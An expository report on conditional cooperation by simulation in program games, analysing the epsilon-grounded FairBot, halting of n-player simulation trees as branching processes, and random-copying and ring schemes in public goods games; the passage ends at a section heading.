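# Conditional cooperation by simulation when many programs simulate one another

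## Programs that run each other: the two-player case

Conditional cooperation by simulation is a method in game theory in which a computer program decides whether to cooperate with another by running the other's code and responding to the action it produces. The method belongs to the study of program games, in which players leave their choices to programs that can read one another's source code. If each program runs the other, the simulations may never end. The known remedy is to give each program a small probability of cooperating without running the other. This works well for two programs. With three or more, each of which has to respond to several others, it is much less clear whether the programs ever stop, how much computation they need and which outcomes they can keep stable. Nearly all the evidence on those questions is mathematical. This report starts with the two-player case because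 every later scheme modifies it.

### Games played by programs

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Oesterheld describes a version in which each of two players either keeps 1 or gives the other player 3. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
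| **Gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Giving is cooperation and keeping is defection. Keeping yields 1 more than giving whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both keep and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both gave. Mutual keeping is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

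In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the source code of all the others as input and outputs an action. The players then collect the payoffs that those actions bring in the original game. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by replacing only their own. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, equivalently describe it as a Nash equilibrium of the larger game whose strategies are programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that such a game might model smart contracts, AI agents whose code other agents can read, and institutions with transparent rules.

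The definition needs a rule for programs that run forever. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which named the concept, avoids the issue by using a programming language without loops, so every program halts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also allows treating a program that never halts as having chosen a default action, such as defection. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in that case and compare only programs that halt against each other with probability 1. The choice matters a good deal once programs run each other, though it matters little for programs that compare texts.

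### Cooperating with exact copies

The oldest cooperative program for the dilemma compares texts. If the opponent's code is identical to its own, it gives; otherwise it keeps. Several authors discovered it independently from the 1980s onwards, and Tennenholtz built a general theory on it. When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program keeps, and the player who switched can get at most 1, by keeping too. Switching therefore lowers that player's payoff by at least 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

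The idea extends to any number of players and to any game. For each player i, Tennenholtz's general program contains a target strategy and a plan for the other players to limit i's payoff. The program compares its text with every other program's. If all the texts match, it plays its part of the target. If player i's text differs, it plays its part of the plan against i.

How far can the others hold a player down? The minimax payoff gives the answer. It is the most a player can secure when all the others act to hold that player down, or in symbols

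v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's actions of u_i),

where u_i is player i's payoff and the others may each randomise. In the dilemma, an opponent who gives with probability p leaves a player with 1 + 3p for keeping and 3p for giving. The harshest choice is p = 0, so the minimax payoff is 1.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it with independently randomised strategies and every player receives at least their minimax payoff. The theorem allows many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In Oesterheld's example in the interview, one player gives all the time and the other only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player still does better than the 1 that punishment would bring. If the second player never gave, the first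 would average 0, which is below the minimax payoff of 1, so no program equilibrium can produce that outcome.

In principle, text comparison achieves everything one could ask for, but it depends on the exact text. An extra space in one of two otherwise identical programs makes them different files, and both players end up with 1. The same happens if one author writes "if the texts are equal, give, otherwise keep" and the other writes "if the texts differ, keep, otherwise give". As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, two authors who can talk beforehand may agree on a file to submit. But authors who write longer programs independently and at different times are unlikely to produce identical text. Oesterheld also conceded that "robustness" in this literature is an intuitive notion that the papers do not usually formalise. The intuition is that how a program treats its opponent should depend on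 what the opponent does, not on details of its text such as spacing.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent cooperates. Two such programs cooperate with each other. But Cooper and colleagues note that when the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, whereas running it is easy.

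### Why plain copying never halts

The simplest program that reacts to behaviour runs the opponent's program with its own code as input, then copies the resulting action. It gives against a program that always gives and keeps against one that always keeps. If one player had to submit this program first and the other could respond, it would be enough to secure cooperation, because the second player would get 3 for giving and 1 for keeping.

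When both players submit the copying program, neither program ever outputs anything. Player 1's program calls player 2's program to find out what it does. That call cannot return until player 2's program has called player 1's program, which must call player 2's program again, and so on without end. Either action would be consistent with copying if both programs took it, but no call ever returns an action to copy.

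Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, supplies that point with a biased coin. The resulting program, the ε-grounded FairBot, works as follows.

1. With probability ε, give, without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise run the opponent's program, with the FairBot's own code as its input.
3. Output whatever action that run returns.

The number ε is the grounding probability. Suppose two of these programs play each other. Player 1's program tosses a coin and most likely simulates player 2's program. The simulated program tosses a new coin and most likely simulates player 1's program, which tosses another. Eventually a coin comes up for stopping, and the program at that depth gives. Each program above it copies the gift from the program it called, until the original program outputs it. Player 2's submitted program starts its own chain of simulations, usually of a different length.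 Both players give with certainty, because every chain, whatever its length, ends in a gift that each program above it copies.

Let E be the expected number of calls in the chain. With probability ε, the first program makes no call. Otherwise it makes one call, and the program it calls faces the same situation. Hence E = (1 − ε)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − ε)/ε. The chance of at least k calls is (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. However, their running time has no fixed upper limit. At ε = 0.01, the average is 99 calls, and about one chain in 150 runs to 500 or more.

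Much of this work is repetitive, and Oesterheld agreed with Filan that it looks wasteful when ε is very small. He suggested that a good compiler could shorten it by detecting that two such programs were facing each other. The compiler could then draw the length of the chain directly from the right distribution, or determine that every link merely copies and output "give" without any calls. But this shortcut depends on recognising the opponent's code, and a program that needed it to finish in time would lose some of the generality that made simulation attractive.

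### When giving is the best reply

Halting and cooperating are not enough for an equilibrium. It must also be the case that no other program does better against the FairBot.

Suppose player 1 submits the ε-grounded FairBot and player 2 submits some other program, which keeps with overall probability q when it faces the FairBot. Compared with always giving, player 2 gains 1 whenever the program keeps, which is q on average. The FairBot simulates with probability 1 − ε, and in the simulation it observes keeping with probability q. It therefore keeps with probability (1 − ε)q, and each time it does so player 2 loses a gift of 3. The net change for player 2 is

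q − 3(1 − ε)q = q(3ε − 2).

This is zero or negative for every q exactly when ε ≤ 2/3. Up to that value, no program earns more than 3 against the FairBot, and two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

The argument depends on the simulated program keeping with the same probability q as the real one. Player 2 would like to submit a program that gives in simulations and keeps in the real game. But in both cases the program receives the FairBot's code and fresh random numbers, so it has no way to distinguish them. The calculation also relies on a player's payoff being the sum of what they keep and what they receive, which means that only the overall frequencies of giving matter, not whether both players keep at the same time.

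A smaller ε makes the punishment harsher and the chains longer. The last column below gives the payoff of a player who always keeps, which is 1 + 3ε, compared with 3 for cooperating.

| ε | Average calls between two FairBots | Payoff from always keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 |

The two players can use different values of ε. Oesterheld states the result in his 2022 note for any two values between 0 and 2/3, provided that at least one is above zero. One grounded program is enough to end the chain, since every second call goes to it. This improves on copy-matching, where any difference between the two files prevents cooperation.

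One objection is that the FairBot is too generous. Against a program that always gives, it also gives and earns 3, when keeping would earn 4. Filan raised this in the interview, and Oesterheld replied that it is hard to say how bad it is. Someone who has thought about strategy may have had a reason to submit such a program, but a program that "cooperates" with everyone may also not be a strategic agent at all. Either way, the equilibrium holds, because another FairBot cannot be exploited. Telling a program that always gives from a FairBot would require running the opponent more than once, and a program that makes two calls where the FairBot makes one can start a tree of calls that never ends.

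### A repeated game inside one move

The FairBot resembles tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld shows that the likeness is exact enough to be useful. The call at the bottom of the chain, where the coin flip ended the simulation, corresponds to the first round, when there is no previous move to copy. Each call above it corresponds to the next round, and the submitted program's output corresponds to the move in the last round. The chain as a whole resembles a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε.

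Other strategies can be turned into programs in the same way. The programmer specifies what the program does when it acts without simulating its opponent, and a policy, written π, for choosing an action in response to the simulated one. One such policy is to copy the simulated action. In a game with several degrees of cooperation, another is to respond slightly more generously, which may gradually lead to a better outcome. Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from. For example, tit for tat loses a little to an opponent who always defects, because it cooperates only in the first round. The FairBot also loses a little to such an opponent, because it cooperates only with probability ε.

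The program observes one action of one opponent, so it can imitate only strategies that depend on nothing but the opponent's last move. It cannot imitate even a simple rule such as "repeat my own last move if the opponent cooperated, and switch if not", because it has no record of its own last move. Imitating strategies with longer memory requires a different design, in which programs control the random numbers that their simulations receive.

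### The same dilemma with more players

To ask how these programs fare in larger groups, one needs a version of the dilemma for any number of players. The standard choice is the linear public goods game. Each of n players has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and all n players receive equal shares of it whether they contributed or not. If c_i is 1 when player i contributes and 0 otherwise, player i's payoff is

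u_i = 1 − c_i + (r/n)(c_1 + … + c_n).

A contributor gets back only r/n of the unit, which is less than 1, so each player always does better by keeping it. The group gains r − 1 from each contribution. If everyone contributes, each player ends with r, and if nobody does, each ends with 1. The minimax payoff is also 1, since the worst the others can do to a player is contribute nothing.

The game of keeping 1 or giving 3 is the special case n = 2 and r = 3/2, with the payoffs multiplied by four and then reduced by three. For two players and a general r, a deviator who keeps with probability q gains (1 − r/2)q and loses (r/2)(1 − ε)q, so two FairBots are in equilibrium when ε ≤ 2 − 2/r. At r = 3/2 this gives the familiar bound of 2/3. At r = 1.1, where cooperation is barely worthwhile, ε can be at most about 0.18, and the average chain is at least 4.5 calls long. Smaller gains from cooperation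 therefore require the programs to simulate each other more often, which takes more computation.

With three players and r = 3/2, each player gets 1.5 if all contribute. If only one player doesn't contribute, that player gets 2 and the other two get 1 each. Cooper and colleagues analyse this game with all payoffs doubled. A FairBot in this game has two opponents to judge, rather than one as in the two-player game.

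## Every program simulates all the others

The obvious way to extend Oesterheld's FairBot to n players is to have it simulate every other player's program. This version works as follows.

1. With probability ε, contribute, without looking at anyone.
2. Otherwise run the programs of all n − 1 other players.
3. Contribute if every one of those runs returns "contribute", and keep otherwise.

For n = 2, this program is the FairBot. If every player submits it and all the simulations end, everyone contributes, as in the two-player case. The difficulty is getting the simulations to end.

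Two FairBots produce a chain of calls, but three of these programs produce a tree, which Cooper and colleagues call "a hydra of simulations". Program 1 calls programs 2 and 3, the simulated program 2 calls 1 and 3, the simulated program 3 calls 1 and 2, and so on. A submitted program's call tree contains every simulation it sets off, directly or indirectly. At ε = 0.1, each call in the two-player chain leads to an average of 0.9 further calls, so the tenth level averages about a third of a call. With three players, each call leads to an average of 1.8 further calls, so the tenth level averages 357 calls and the twentieth about 127,000.

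A program can run the others one at a time and stop at the first one that keeps. This saves no work against programs of its own kind, because none of them ever returns "keep".

### The call tree as a branching process

A branching process models a population in which each individual has a random number of children, independently of the others and with the same probabilities. The simplest version, the Galton–Watson process, counts the individuals in each generation. In a call tree, the individuals are calls, and the children of a call are the calls it makes directly. The program halts if the population dies out. The model fits exactly because every simulated program draws fresh random numbers and has no information about its depth in the tree.

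What matters most is the mean number of children, m. *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits* (2015) gives the standard terms: the process is sub-critical if m is below 1, critical if m equals 1 and super-critical if m is above 1. Extinction is certain in the sub-critical case and, with one exception, in the critical case. In the super-critical case the population may survive forever. Here a call makes n − 1 new calls with probability 1 − ε and none with probability ε, so

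m = (n − 1)(1 − ε).

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* uses the same count to explain why the FairBot is hard to extend beyond two players.

The exception is a population in which every individual has exactly one child, which never dies out even though its mean is 1. The plain copying program from the two-player case is an example. Adding a grounding probability ε lowers its mean to 1 − ε, so any ε above zero ends the two-player chain. With three players the mean starts at 2, so ε must be large enough to halve it.

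### Three programs

For three players the halting probability has a simple formula, which Cooper and colleagues approach in an appendix to their paper. Let f(t) be the probability that a program's call tree is at most t levels deep. A tree of depth 0 makes no calls, so f(0) = ε. For a tree to be at most t levels deep, either the program makes no calls, or it makes two and each of those starts a tree at most t − 1 levels deep. The two trees are independent, which gives

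f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)².

At ε = 0.1 the sequence begins 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107, 0.1110 and then hardly moves. Cooper and colleagues show that it can never pass ε/(1 − ε). It starts below that value, since f(0) = ε. And if f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then

f(t) ≤ ε + (1 − ε) · ε²/(1 − ε)² = ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε).

So f(t) stays below the bound at every depth, and it converges to the bound when ε is below 1/2. The sequence is increasing and bounded, so it has a limit x, which must satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x². The only solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the limit can't be 1 because the bound is less than 1.

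At ε = 0.1 the limit is 1/9, so each submitted program halts one time in nine. Since their trees are independent, all three halt only one time in 729. The next table shows how these probabilities change with ε.

| ε | New calls per call | Chance that a program halts | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.010 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.111 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.429 | infinite |
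| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.667 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |

The runs that halt are mostly uninteresting because the program usually contributes without simulating the others. At ε = 0.1, a program does this with probability 0.1 and halts with probability 0.111, so about nine in ten programs that halt did so without simulating any others. Programs that do simulate the others tend not to halt.

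In the row for ε = 0.5, the program is certain to halt, yet its average number of calls is infinite. The average number of calls at each level is m to the power of the level, so at m = 1 there is an average of one call at every level, and the sum over infinitely many levels is infinite. Half of all runs make no calls, but about one in 40 makes 1,000 or more, and about one in 1,250 makes a million or more. These long runs are common enough to make the average infinite. When m is below 1, the average total is m/(1 − m), which is 4 at ε = 0.6 and 49 at ε = 0.51.

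### Larger groups

Cooper and colleagues also prove that any program that makes more than one simulation on average has a halting probability below 1. They do not give thresholds for particular group sizes, so the figures below for n players are calculations from their argument.

With n players the recursion becomes f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)^(n − 1). Let g(x) = ε + (1 − ε)x^(n − 1). The curve y = g(x) starts at height ε when x = 0, above the line y = x, and meets that line at (1, 1), where the curve's slope is m. If m is above 1, the curve is below the line just before x = 1, so it must have crossed the line at some smaller x. As t grows, f(t) increases from ε towards that smaller x and never exceeds it.

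If m is at most 1, there is no earlier crossing. As *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) explains in its account of branching processes, the curve bends upwards, which keeps it above the diagonal all the way to the corner. The recursion then climbs to 1. Halting is therefore certain exactly when (n − 1)(1 − ε) ≤ 1, or

ε ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1),

apart from the case of two players with ε = 0, where the programs copy each other forever. For three or more players, the average number of calls at the threshold itself is infinite, as it is for three players at ε = 0.5.

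| Players | Chance of halting at ε = 0.1 | Chance of halting at ε = 0.5 | Smallest ε at which halting is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.111 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.618 | 2/3 |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.9 |

With eleven players and ε = 0.1, a program that simulates the others starts ten trees of simulations, and it halts only if all ten end. This almost never happens, so the program's chance of halting is almost equal to its chance of contributing without simulating the others. Halting is certain only if each program contributes blindly with probability at least 0.9. Filan remarked to Oesterheld in their interview on the podcast AXRP that even with three players, a program with ε above a half is "not really simulating much".

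Mixing large and small numbers of simulations doesn't avoid the problem. A program might simulate everyone on some occasions, one player on others and nobody the rest of the time. The general result covers every such mixture, and if all the programs use the same one, each can run at most one simulation on average without running into the problem. One option is to simulate only one other player, which leads to a different scheme. Another is to make the simulations stop together, which means the trees are no longer independent.

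The scheme is also less tolerant than the FairBot. In the two-player game, one grounded program was enough to end the chain, whatever the other did. With three players, suppose that two choose ε = 0.1 and the third chooses a larger value, δ. Each call to one of the first two programs leads on average to 0.9 calls to the other and 0.9 calls to the third, and each call to the third leads on average to 2(1 − δ) calls to the first two. The programs are certain to halt only if 0.9 + 1.8(1 − δ) ≤ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.944. The third program would have to contribute blindly about 94% of the time to compensate for the other two.

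### What is left of deterrence

A high ε makes the programs halt, but it also makes them lenient. Suppose one player replaces the program with one that always keeps. Each of the other n − 1 programs looks at the group with probability 1 − ε, finds the defector and keeps as well. With probability ε it contributes without looking. The defector therefore provokes

(n − 1)(1 − ε)

further defections on average. This is m again, the same number that decides whether the programs halt. If halting is certain, m is at most 1, so a constant defector provokes at most one further defection on average, no matter how large the group is. At the threshold for eleven players, each of the ten others has only a one-in-ten chance of responding.

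In the linear public goods game it is easy to say what that is worth. A player who keeps gains 1 − r/n, and every further defection costs this player r/n. Constant defection does not pay if

1 − r/n ≤ m · r/n, or equivalently r ≥ n/(1 + m).

Since m can be at most 1, programs can sustain cooperation only if r ≥ n/2. For two players this adds no restriction, because r is already above 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier bound ε ≤ 2 − 2/r. For eleven players, the pot must multiply contributions by at least 5.5. Each unit contributed must return at least half a unit to every member, whatever the group's size. Programs that compare texts can sustain full contribution in this game for any r above 1, including values between 1 and n/2, where simulating programs cannot sustain cooperation.

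A player who keeps only some of the time would do worse than one who always keeps. With three players at ε = 1/2, if one player's program keeps one time in ten, each of the other two keeps with probability 1/11, because it may observe the defector directly or observe the third program responding to the defector. Together, the two keep about 0.18 times per game, or 1.8 times for each defection by the first player. A constant defector provokes only 1 further defection for each of its own, because a program that has already observed one player keeping does nothing extra when it observes a second. Keeping all the time is therefore the hardest deviation to deter, and the condition r ≥ n/(1 + m) is enough to rule out the others. The same amplification applies to accidental errors, which is a drawback.

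The three-player game with r = 3/2 falls exactly on the boundary. A player who always keeps their unit also gets half a unit from each other player who contributes. Each of the other two contributes with probability ε, so the expected total is 1 + ε. This is more than the 1.5 from full contribution when ε is above 1/2. When ε is below 1/2, defecting earns less than full contribution, but the programs may not halt. Only ε = 1/2 satisfies both requirements, and at that value the defector neither gains nor loses, and the average number of calls is infinite.

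Keeping the average number of calls per program finite requires a higher r. With eleven players and an average of nine calls, m is 0.9 and r must be at least 5.8. If the average is one call, m is 0.5 and r must be at least 7.3.

Giving players different values of ε doesn't avoid the limit either. Suppose that each player, by defecting, would provoke more than one further defection on average. Then when every program runs once, each receives more than one call on average from the others. Each call runs a program again, so the expected number of calls grows at every level, and the programs may never halt. So if halting is certain, at least one player can defect and expect to provoke no more than one other defection. That player will contribute only if r ≥ n/2.

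The limit is on the number of punishers, so how much it matters depends on the game. The public goods game is a hard case because each punisher does only a little damage. The scheme would work better if one other player's defection were enough to wipe out the defector's gain. At the threshold for eleven players, the chance that at least one of the ten others responds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Accepting that some programs never finish

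One might keep ε small and count a program that never halts as having kept its unit, a kind of default rule that Oesterheld's 2022 note allows. In the three-player game with r = 3/2 and ε = 0.1, each program then contributes with probability only 1/9, and each player gets about 1.06 on average. A player who switches to always keeping their unit gets 1.1 on average, so the programs are not in equilibrium.

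Always contributing would be an even better reply. A program that always contributes makes no calls, so the other two are left with an ordinary two-player chain, which ends. All three then contribute and get 1.5. But this arrangement is unstable too. If one of the two remaining simulators switches to always keeping, the unconditional contributor still contributes and the last simulator does so one time in ten, so the player who switched gets 1.55 rather than 1.5.

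A time limit raises similar problems. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then, and notes that this program can defect against a FairBot that would have cooperated. With three or more players and a small ε, simulations usually don't finish in time, so programs with this rule would mostly defect against one another. Contributing after a time-out would avoid that, but it would reward slow defection, because a player could submit a program that idles until the others stop waiting for it and then keeps.

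## Each program simulates only one other

If each program simulates at most one other, the simulations form a chain rather than a tree, and the chain ends with probability 1 if the grounding probability is above zero. But each program then has to judge the whole group from one player's action. Cooper and colleagues show that this is enough in some three-player games, including a three-player prisoner's dilemma, but not in at least one other game.

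### Copying one player at random

In their three-player dilemma, each player who cooperates gives 1 to everyone, themselves included, and each player who defects keeps 2 instead. It is the public goods game with r = 3/2 and doubled payoffs. A player's own payoff depends on how many of the other two cooperate:

| | Both others cooperate | One other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
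| **Cooperate** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each player submits the following program.

1. With probability ε, cooperate, without looking at anyone.
2. Otherwise choose one of the other two players, with equal chances, and run that player's program.
3. Output whatever action that run returns.

In a typical run, player 1's program might pick player 3 and call its program. That program picks player 2, whose program picks player 3 again, and this second copy of player 3's program happens to stop and cooperate. The action then passes back up the chain, and player 1 cooperates. The chain moves among the three players, but its length follows the same rule as in the two-player game, averaging (1 − ε)/ε calls. Every chain ends in cooperation, so all three players cooperate and get 3 each.

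Now suppose that player 1 submits some other program, which defects with overall probability q. Let p be the probability that player 2 defects as a result. By symmetry, player 3 also defects with probability p. Player 2's program simulates player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and then observes a defection with probability q. It simulates player 3 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and then observes a defection with probability p. So

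p = q(1 − ε)/2 + p(1 − ε)/2,

which gives

p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Each time player 1 defects, they gain 1, because they keep 2 and forgo the 1 they would have received from their own cooperation. Each defection by another player costs them 1. The net change is

q − 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) = q(3ε − 1)/(1 + ε),

which is zero or negative exactly when ε ≤ 1/3. Up to that value the three programs are in equilibrium.

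| ε | Average calls per program | Chance that each other player reacts to a constant defector | Constant defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.98 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.82 | 2.36 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

When every program simulated both of the others, ε = 1/2 was the only possible value, and the average number of calls was infinite. If each program simulates only one other, a defector can lose by a clear margin and the programs still finish after a few calls.

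Programs that simulate fewer players deter defection better because they pass on what they observe. At ε = 0.1, player 2's program simulates a constant defector directly only 45% of the time. But it can also simulate player 3's program, which may have simulated the defector or another copy of player 2's program that did. These indirect routes raise the chance of a reaction from 45% to 82%. A program that simulates everyone gains nothing from such routes against a constant defector, and it can simulate the others only half the time if it is to be certain of halting.

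Random copying can also work when players choose different values of ε. One grounded program is enough to end every chain, because a random chain must eventually reach that program and will keep returning to it until it stops. For cooperation to be stable as well, the players must be strict enough on average. If two of them choose ε = 0.1, the third can choose anything up to about 0.53. When everyone simulated everyone, the third program needed an ε of about 0.94 or more just to make them all halt.

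### What happens as the group grows

Cooper and colleagues work through only the three-player case. The n-player formulas below, for random copying and for rings, extend their argument.

With n players, a program that looks at all chooses one of n − 1 others. One of these is the defector, and the remaining n − 2 react with the same probability p as the program itself. The equation becomes

p = (1 − ε) · (q + (n − 2)p)/(n − 1),

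and its solution is

p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε(n − 2)).

For n = 2 this is the FairBot's (1 − ε)q, and for n = 3 it is the formula above. The fraction multiplying q is the probability that a chain moving at random from player to player reaches the defector before stopping.

In the linear public goods game, where keeping gains 1 − r/n and each further defection costs r/n, cooperation is stable if each defection provokes at least (n − r)/r others. Since n − 1 players may react, the condition is

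(n − 1)(1 − ε)/(1 + ε(n − 2)) ≥ (n − r)/r,

which rearranges to

ε ≤ n(r − 1)/(n² − 2n + r).

The right-hand side is positive for every r above 1, so random copying, like text comparison, can sustain full contribution whenever contributing benefits the group at all. The scheme in which everyone simulates everyone needed r to be at least n/2 if the programs were certain to halt.

But the permitted ε falls quickly as the group grows. At r = 3 it is about 0.24 for ten players and 0.02 for a hundred. The average chain at the limit has

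(n − 1)(n − r)/(n(r − 1))

calls, which is close to n/(r − 1) in a large group. With r fixed, then, the chain must lengthen roughly in proportion to the number of players: about 3 calls for ten players, 48 for a hundred and 498 for a thousand.

This is because the number of reactions needed to deter a defection grows with the group, while the average number it provokes stays below (1 − ε)/ε, the average length of a chain. (The left-hand side of the stability condition approaches this value as n grows but never reaches it.) Roughly, each of the n − 1 other players starts a chain, and each call in it has about one chance in n − 1 of landing on the defector. Adding players adds chains but makes each one less likely to reach the defector, and the two effects nearly cancel. More reactions are needed in a larger group because each one takes only r/n from the defector. In a group of 100 with r =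 3, a player who keeps their unit gains 0.97 and loses 0.03 for each player who defects in response, so deterrence requires more than 32 such responses on average. At the limiting ε, each of the 99 others has about a one-in-three chance of reacting, nearly always through a chain of other programs, since it calls the defector directly only about 1% of the time.

The harm each player can do matters more than the size of the group. If r grows with the group so that each contribution always returns 0.3 to every member, the limit on ε rises slightly, from 0.24 for ten players to 0.295 for a hundred, and approaches 0.3. The chains stay between two and three calls long. A committee can therefore be large without needing longer chains if each member's effort noticeably benefits every other member. Large groups are harder when the total return on a contribution is fixed, because each member's share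 shrinks as the group grows.

### A check from repeated games

The FairBot corresponds to tit for tat, and random copying corresponds to proportional tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games with many players. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) describes this strategy. A player who uses it cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round. If seven of nine others cooperated, the player cooperates with probability 7/9. A program that picks one of the nine at random and copies that player's action also cooperates with probability 7/9, but it only has to observe one player.

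Hilbe and colleagues note that earlier research had mostly extended tit for tat to groups with a threshold rule, under which a player cooperates if at least some fixed number of others did. The program that simulates everyone and cooperates only if all of them cooperate uses a rule of this kind. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that the proportional version may be the more natural extension, because in an infinitely repeated game it guarantees a player the same average payoff as the rest of the group, whatever the others do. For programs, the proportional version also has the practical advantage of needing only one sample, while a threshold rule requires counting how many others cooperate.

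Repeated games also provide a check on the formula for ε. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, study a linear public goods game in which another round follows each round with probability δ. They consider strategies that let one player enforce a linear relation between their own payoff and the average payoff of the others. Some of these strategies are "generous", meaning that the player who uses one accepts the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation. Govaert and Cao found that generous strategies can form a Nash equilibrium only if

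δ ≥ (n − r)(n − 1)/((n − 1)² + (r − 1)).

In a chain of simulations, 1 − ε corresponds to δ. Substituting 1 − ε for δ and rearranging gives exactly ε ≤ n(r − 1)/(n² − 2n + r). Govaert and Cao reach their threshold by a different argument, and they note that proportional tit for tat falls outside their class of strategies once the game has a finite expected length. Because the two arguments differ, the matching results are good evidence that the algebra is right and that the limit comes from the game itself.

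### A ring of programs

Random choice is somewhat wasteful because a chain can return to players it has already visited while others go unexamined. Cooper and colleagues mention an alternative for three players, a ring in which each program simulates the next and the last simulates the first. The ring extends to any number of players. As before, each program cooperates without simulating with probability ε and otherwise copies the move of the program it simulates.

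If one player defects with probability q, the program that simulates this player directly defects with probability (1 − ε)q. The program that simulates that one defects with probability (1 − ε)²q, and so on around the ring. A program d places away reacts with probability (1 − ε)^d for each defection, so in the public goods game cooperation is stable if

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … + (1 − ε)^(n − 1) ≥ (n − r)/r.

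For three players and r = 3/2, this allows ε up to about 0.38, compared with 1/3 for random copying. The next table compares the two schemes in larger groups at r = 3.

| Players | Further defections needed | Largest ε, random choice | Average calls | Largest ε, ring | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.24 | 3.2 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 0.020 | 48 | 0.028 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 332.3 | 0.0020 | 498 | 0.0028 | 353 |

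For any ε, a ring of three or more deters defection better than random copying. The other players in a ring are on average n/2 calls away from the defector, while a randomly moving chain takes n − 1 calls on average to reach a particular player. But the ring reduces the number of calls only by a constant factor. A defection in a ring also provokes fewer than (1 − ε)/ε others, so the chains must still grow roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

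This saving requires prior agreement, because every author has to know the order of the ring and write a program for one place in it. If ten authors each picked one fixed player to simulate, at random and without consulting one another, then on average three or four players would have nobody simulating them. Any of those players could defect without provoking a reaction. Random copying doesn't require this coordination, since each program needs only a list of the other players.

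A ring is also easier to break. Suppose that one of ten players submits a program that always contributes. In the ring, the player whom this program was supposed to simulate can now keep their unit at no risk, because no other program simulates that player directly. With random copying, chains of simulation can still reach the defector by other routes. Some chains end at the unconditional contributor instead, which weakens deterrence, but at r = 3 cooperation among the rest remains stable for ε up to about 0.14, down from 0.24. With two unconditional contributors, even an ε very close to zero no longer deters defection.

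The direction of the ring matters too, at least when players affect one another unequally. Population biologists have studied a game in which each player can help only the next person on a ring, paying a cost to give that person a larger benefit. Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity*, restates an older result by Boyd and Richerson about players who help the next person as long as the previous one has helped them. If another round follows each round with probability w, nobody gains by switching to constant refusal when

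w^(N − 1) > cost/benefit,

where N is the number of players. A refusal has to travel all the way round the ring before it harms the player who started it, and at each step it may be too late.

The same condition, with 1 − ε in place of w, applies to programs that play this game and simulate the player who gives to them. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, ε can be at most about 0.115 for ten players and 0.011 for a hundred. These limits are considerably stricter than those for the ring in the public goods game, where every player who reacts harms the defector at once. But if each program simulates the player it gives to, the player who gives to the defector discovers the defection directly and stops giving. The condition is then 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, or ε ≤ 2/3, which is the bound for two FairBots and does not depend on the number of players. So an agreement on who simulates whom can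 allow a larger ε as well as save a few calls, provided that the players who can punish simulate the players they may have to punish.

Networks in which each player has a few neighbours lie between a ring and random choice from the whole group. Masuda tested the helping game numerically on networks of 20 and 200 players, and found that small triangles make cooperation only slightly easier, even though a refusal could return to its source quickly through them. Cooperation also becomes harder in larger populations, even when triangles are common. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) reports that the range of strategies that reward cooperation shrinks sharply as the population grows if people respond to whatever they last experienced from anyone, but stays roughly constant if they respond to a particular partner's past behaviour or reputation. These are models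 of people and populations, so they don't address halting. But a program that copies a randomly chosen player is in much the same position as someone who responds to their last experience with anyone, and its ability to deter defection in a large group is weak for a similar reason.

### When it matters who defected first

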